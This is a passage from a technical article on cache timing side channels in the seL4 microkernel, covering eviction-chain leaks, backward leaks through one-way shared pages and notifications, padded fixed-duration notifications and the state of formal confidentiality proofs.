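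The spy watched the first page, and the Trojan used the other eight. If the Trojan did nothing, the kernel's preloading filled each set with the first eight lines, and the ninth evicted one of them at random, so the spy's line was missing 12.5% of the time. If the Trojan had already read its eight lines, loading the spy's line evicted one of those. Preloading later reached the missing line and reloaded it, which evicted another line, and so on. Each step of this "eviction chain" might evict the spy's line. If every line in the set is equally likely to be evicted, the spy's line is missing about 20% of the time.

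A 14-page buffer, which allows longer chains, leaked 118 millibits on first use, against a noise bound of 2.3, even though the test preloaded the buffer once before the programs started. The leak faded over the next ten uses. Ten uses at the initial rate would leak little more than one bit, so this Trojan and spy could not have stolen a key through one such buffer. The leak through the two-page buffer is more serious because it persisted.

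### Why each result was right

Ge and colleagues' result holds for the programs and the two chips they measured. It is weak evidence about preloading itself, because the kernel also had separate images, which may have closed the channel on their own.

The 2023 analysis was about what a kernel can guarantee on any cache. A method without that guarantee may still work on a given chip, so the analysis didn't imply that the 2019 kernel leaked. Sethu found a cache on which the method fails, using buffers shared between programs rather than the kernel's data. This confirms the analysis but doesn't show that Haswell leaked.

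The formal work revealed the weakness before anyone had seen a leak, and the usual long experiment would have missed the nine-page case. But measurement also revealed something that the formal work had not led anyone to expect. Buckley and colleagues believed that nearly all the shared kernel data could be divided between partitions. They expected the small remainder to be public scheduling data that would need no preloading, because the kernel uses it only during a switch and always in the same order. The later version for Cheshire keeps this remainder in memory that the outer cache never holds.

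Sethu measured a leak of 31 millibits through the time taken to switch partitions, against a noise bound of 2.2 millibits, and attributed it to scheduler data. Preloading that data made the leak disappear, but Sethu calls this workaround fragile and says the real cause may be something else. Nobody had proved that this kernel was free of timing leaks, so the leak did not contradict any theorem, but reviewing the code had not been enough to rule it out.

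### How a one-way connection leaks backwards

To isolate two partitions completely, the kernel only has to keep each one away from everything the other uses. A one-way connection requires something both partitions can access, and using it in the permitted direction can also send information back.

Partition 1 may write to the shared page, but partition 2 may only read it. When partition 2 reads the page, the processor loads parts of it into the cache and may evict other data. Sison points out that partition 1 can then detect the change by timing its own accesses. A Trojan in partition 2 can therefore send a bit of the key by either reading the page or not reading it.

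Changing the page's colour doesn't help. If the page has partition 1's colour, partition 2's reads evict partition 1's data. If it has partition 2's colour, partition 2's other work can evict the page, and partition 1 will detect the eviction when it next writes there. If the page has its own colour, partition 2's reads still determine which parts of it are in the cache.

Notifications have a similar problem. To deliver a signal from partition 1, the kernel must access partition 2's memory, which is faster if the data is already in the cache. The kernel also accesses different addresses depending on whether a thread in partition 2 is waiting. Padding the call to a fixed length would hide the difference in time but not the difference in addresses, because partition 1 resumes on the same core immediately, without a flush, and could find the kernel's traces in the first-level caches.

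The 2013 confidentiality proof permits both connections and rules out any flow back through stored state. When Sethu timed an ordinary notification on Cheshire, the spy received everything the Trojan sent, 1.0 bit per input. These results are compatible because the proof's model cannot represent how long a call takes. The call leaves the same values in partition 1 whether or not a thread is waiting, but its duration differs.

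### A notification with a fixed duration

Sethu built a separate kind of notification for signalling between partitions. Sending a signal only records it. The kernel delivers it at the start of partition 2's next slice, so the flush on the way back to partition 1 removes all traces the delivery left inside the core. The sending code has no branches that depend on the notification's state and is padded to always take the same time.

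The notification's memory has the receiver's colour. If it had the sender's, accessing it could evict the kernel code that runs at the end of the system call, and the kernel would have to pad the whole call.

The one change in behaviour is that if partition 1 sends several signals in one slice, they wake only one thread in partition 2. Waking an unlimited number of threads could make the switch so long that it delayed a third partition, and the delay would reveal the communication to that partition.

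Padding turned out to be harder than it sounds. The 2023 model by Sison and colleagues assumes that the kernel can wait until an exact time. A real waiting loop checks the clock only once per pass, which took five cycles here. If an operation takes *x* cycles, the target is *T* and each pass takes *n* cycles, the loop ends at

*T* + ((*x* − *T*) mod *n*).

With a target of 700 cycles, an operation that takes 200 cycles ends at 700, but one that takes 203 ends at 703. This difference leaked 85 millibits per input. Sethu fixed it by jumping into a row of no-op instructions at the point that makes up the missing cycles. The leak fell to 0.1 millibits, below the noise bound of 0.4 millibits.

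The table compares the two kinds of notification, in millibits per input, with noise bounds in brackets. The cache rows give the stronger of two tests on ordinary notifications, and the same test on the new kind:

| What revealed partition 2's activity | Ordinary notification | New notification |
|---|---|---|
| Time to signal, depending on whether a thread is waiting | 1,000 | 0.1 (0.2) |
| Time to signal, depending on what is in the outer cache | 232 | 0.9 (1.1) |
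| Traces in the first-level data cache | 991 | 0.3 (0.7) |
| Traces in the first-level instruction cache | 585 | 0.6 (1.1) |

Sending a signal takes 11% longer than before if the data is in the cache. Delivering a signal adds about 2,800 cycles to a partition switch, or 56 microseconds at Cheshire's 50 MHz. The padding assumes a worst case of 250 cycles, which Sethu rounded up from 230, the longest of 10,000 measured runs. A case that the test didn't trigger would reopen the channel if it took longer than that.

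### Four ways to share a page

The safest method that works with page colouring is to give each partition its own copy of the page, in its own colour, instead of sharing one. The kernel or a trusted program copies the contents across at the switch from writer to reader. The copying time is padded because it depends on what is in the cache.

All of Sethu's leak measurements for this method were at or below their noise bounds, but those bounds ranged from 12 to 44 millibits, so the tests could have missed leaks of that size. The method is also slow. The padding had to allow 55,000 cycles (1.1 milliseconds) per page in the kernel and 30,000 in a trusted program. Sethu couldn't explain why the kernel was slower.

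| Method | Effect on the backward leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy between separate buffers | No leak detected | About 19–34% overhead per page, according to Sison |
| Reserve a colour for shared memory | Not enough on its own | One of only 16 colours on typical Arm boards, or one of four on Sethu's platform |
| Reserve a colour and preload the buffer | Still leaks if the buffer has more pages than a set has lines | The reserved colour, plus loading time at every switch |
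| Give the buffer its own cache region and flush it | Should close the leak if the flush is padded | New hardware, and a flush at every switch |

The last method uses a cache that the kernel can repartition while the system is running. The kernel chooses how many cache sets each region gets and which addresses belong to it, and it can flush one region without affecting the others. A shared buffer can then have a small region instead of a whole colour. Flushing that region at every switch empties it, whatever the eviction policy, which removes any sign of which parts partition 2 read.

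Cheshire has such a cache, but using it means giving up page colouring, because both methods divide the same cache sets. Sethu considered that too much work for a thesis. The seL4 researchers have since made the change. Sison argues that manufacturers would find it far easier to provide a flush operation than the accurate model of their eviction policies needed to verify the preloading method.

Other processors have some of what this method needs. Sethu notes that x86 and Arm can already flush chosen addresses from the cache. For a proof, Buckley and colleagues say, the flush would also have to reset any state that the cache uses to decide what to evict next. Newer Arm designs can also include MPAM, which labels each memory request with a partition number. On some chips, MPAM can reserve one line in every cache set for a shared buffer, which would work alongside colouring. Arm lets each chip's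 designers decide which parts of the memory system support MPAM.

### Proving that only the message gets through

Sison calls the policy in the 2013 proof "all or nothing", so in a model that includes caches, allowing writes to the shared page would also allow every leak through partition 1's caches.

The problem is worse if the design needs a signal in the other direction. When a trusted program does the copying, Sethu's design uses two notifications, one each way, so that the copying program runs once per turn and doesn't block the others. Under the 2013 rules, partition 2's right to send even that one signal creates an arrow from partition 2 to partition 1, so the theorem would no longer protect the key at all.

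Sison and colleagues defined a more precise policy in 2023. Under that policy, the shared page would let through only the bytes that partition 1 writes there, and a notification would let through only the signal. The 2013 property is a special case of the 2023 one, in which every permitted flow includes the sender's entire contents.

A more precise policy isn't enough, because the existing plan for seL4 relies on the kernel touching only the running partition's addresses. Sending one of Sethu's notifications breaks this rule because the kernel writes to memory in partition 2's colour while running on behalf of partition 1. A proof would have to treat this as an exception and show that the access never depends on partition 2's secrets. Buckley and colleagues expected to need a more sophisticated version of the "dirty" stage, in which the kernel may touch both partitions' addresses. Sethu's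 sending code seems well suited to such a proof because it performs the same operations every time. Copying in the kernel may also be easier to verify than it seems, because the kernel touches both buffers only during a switch.

Sison reported at the seL4 Summit on 2 September 2026 that Sethu's notifications and both versions of copying were running on Cheshire. The researchers had moved on to the repartitionable cache but were still adding the padding for its flush.

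The proofs were much further behind. One-way messages had a proof only in the generic model from 2023, not in seL4.
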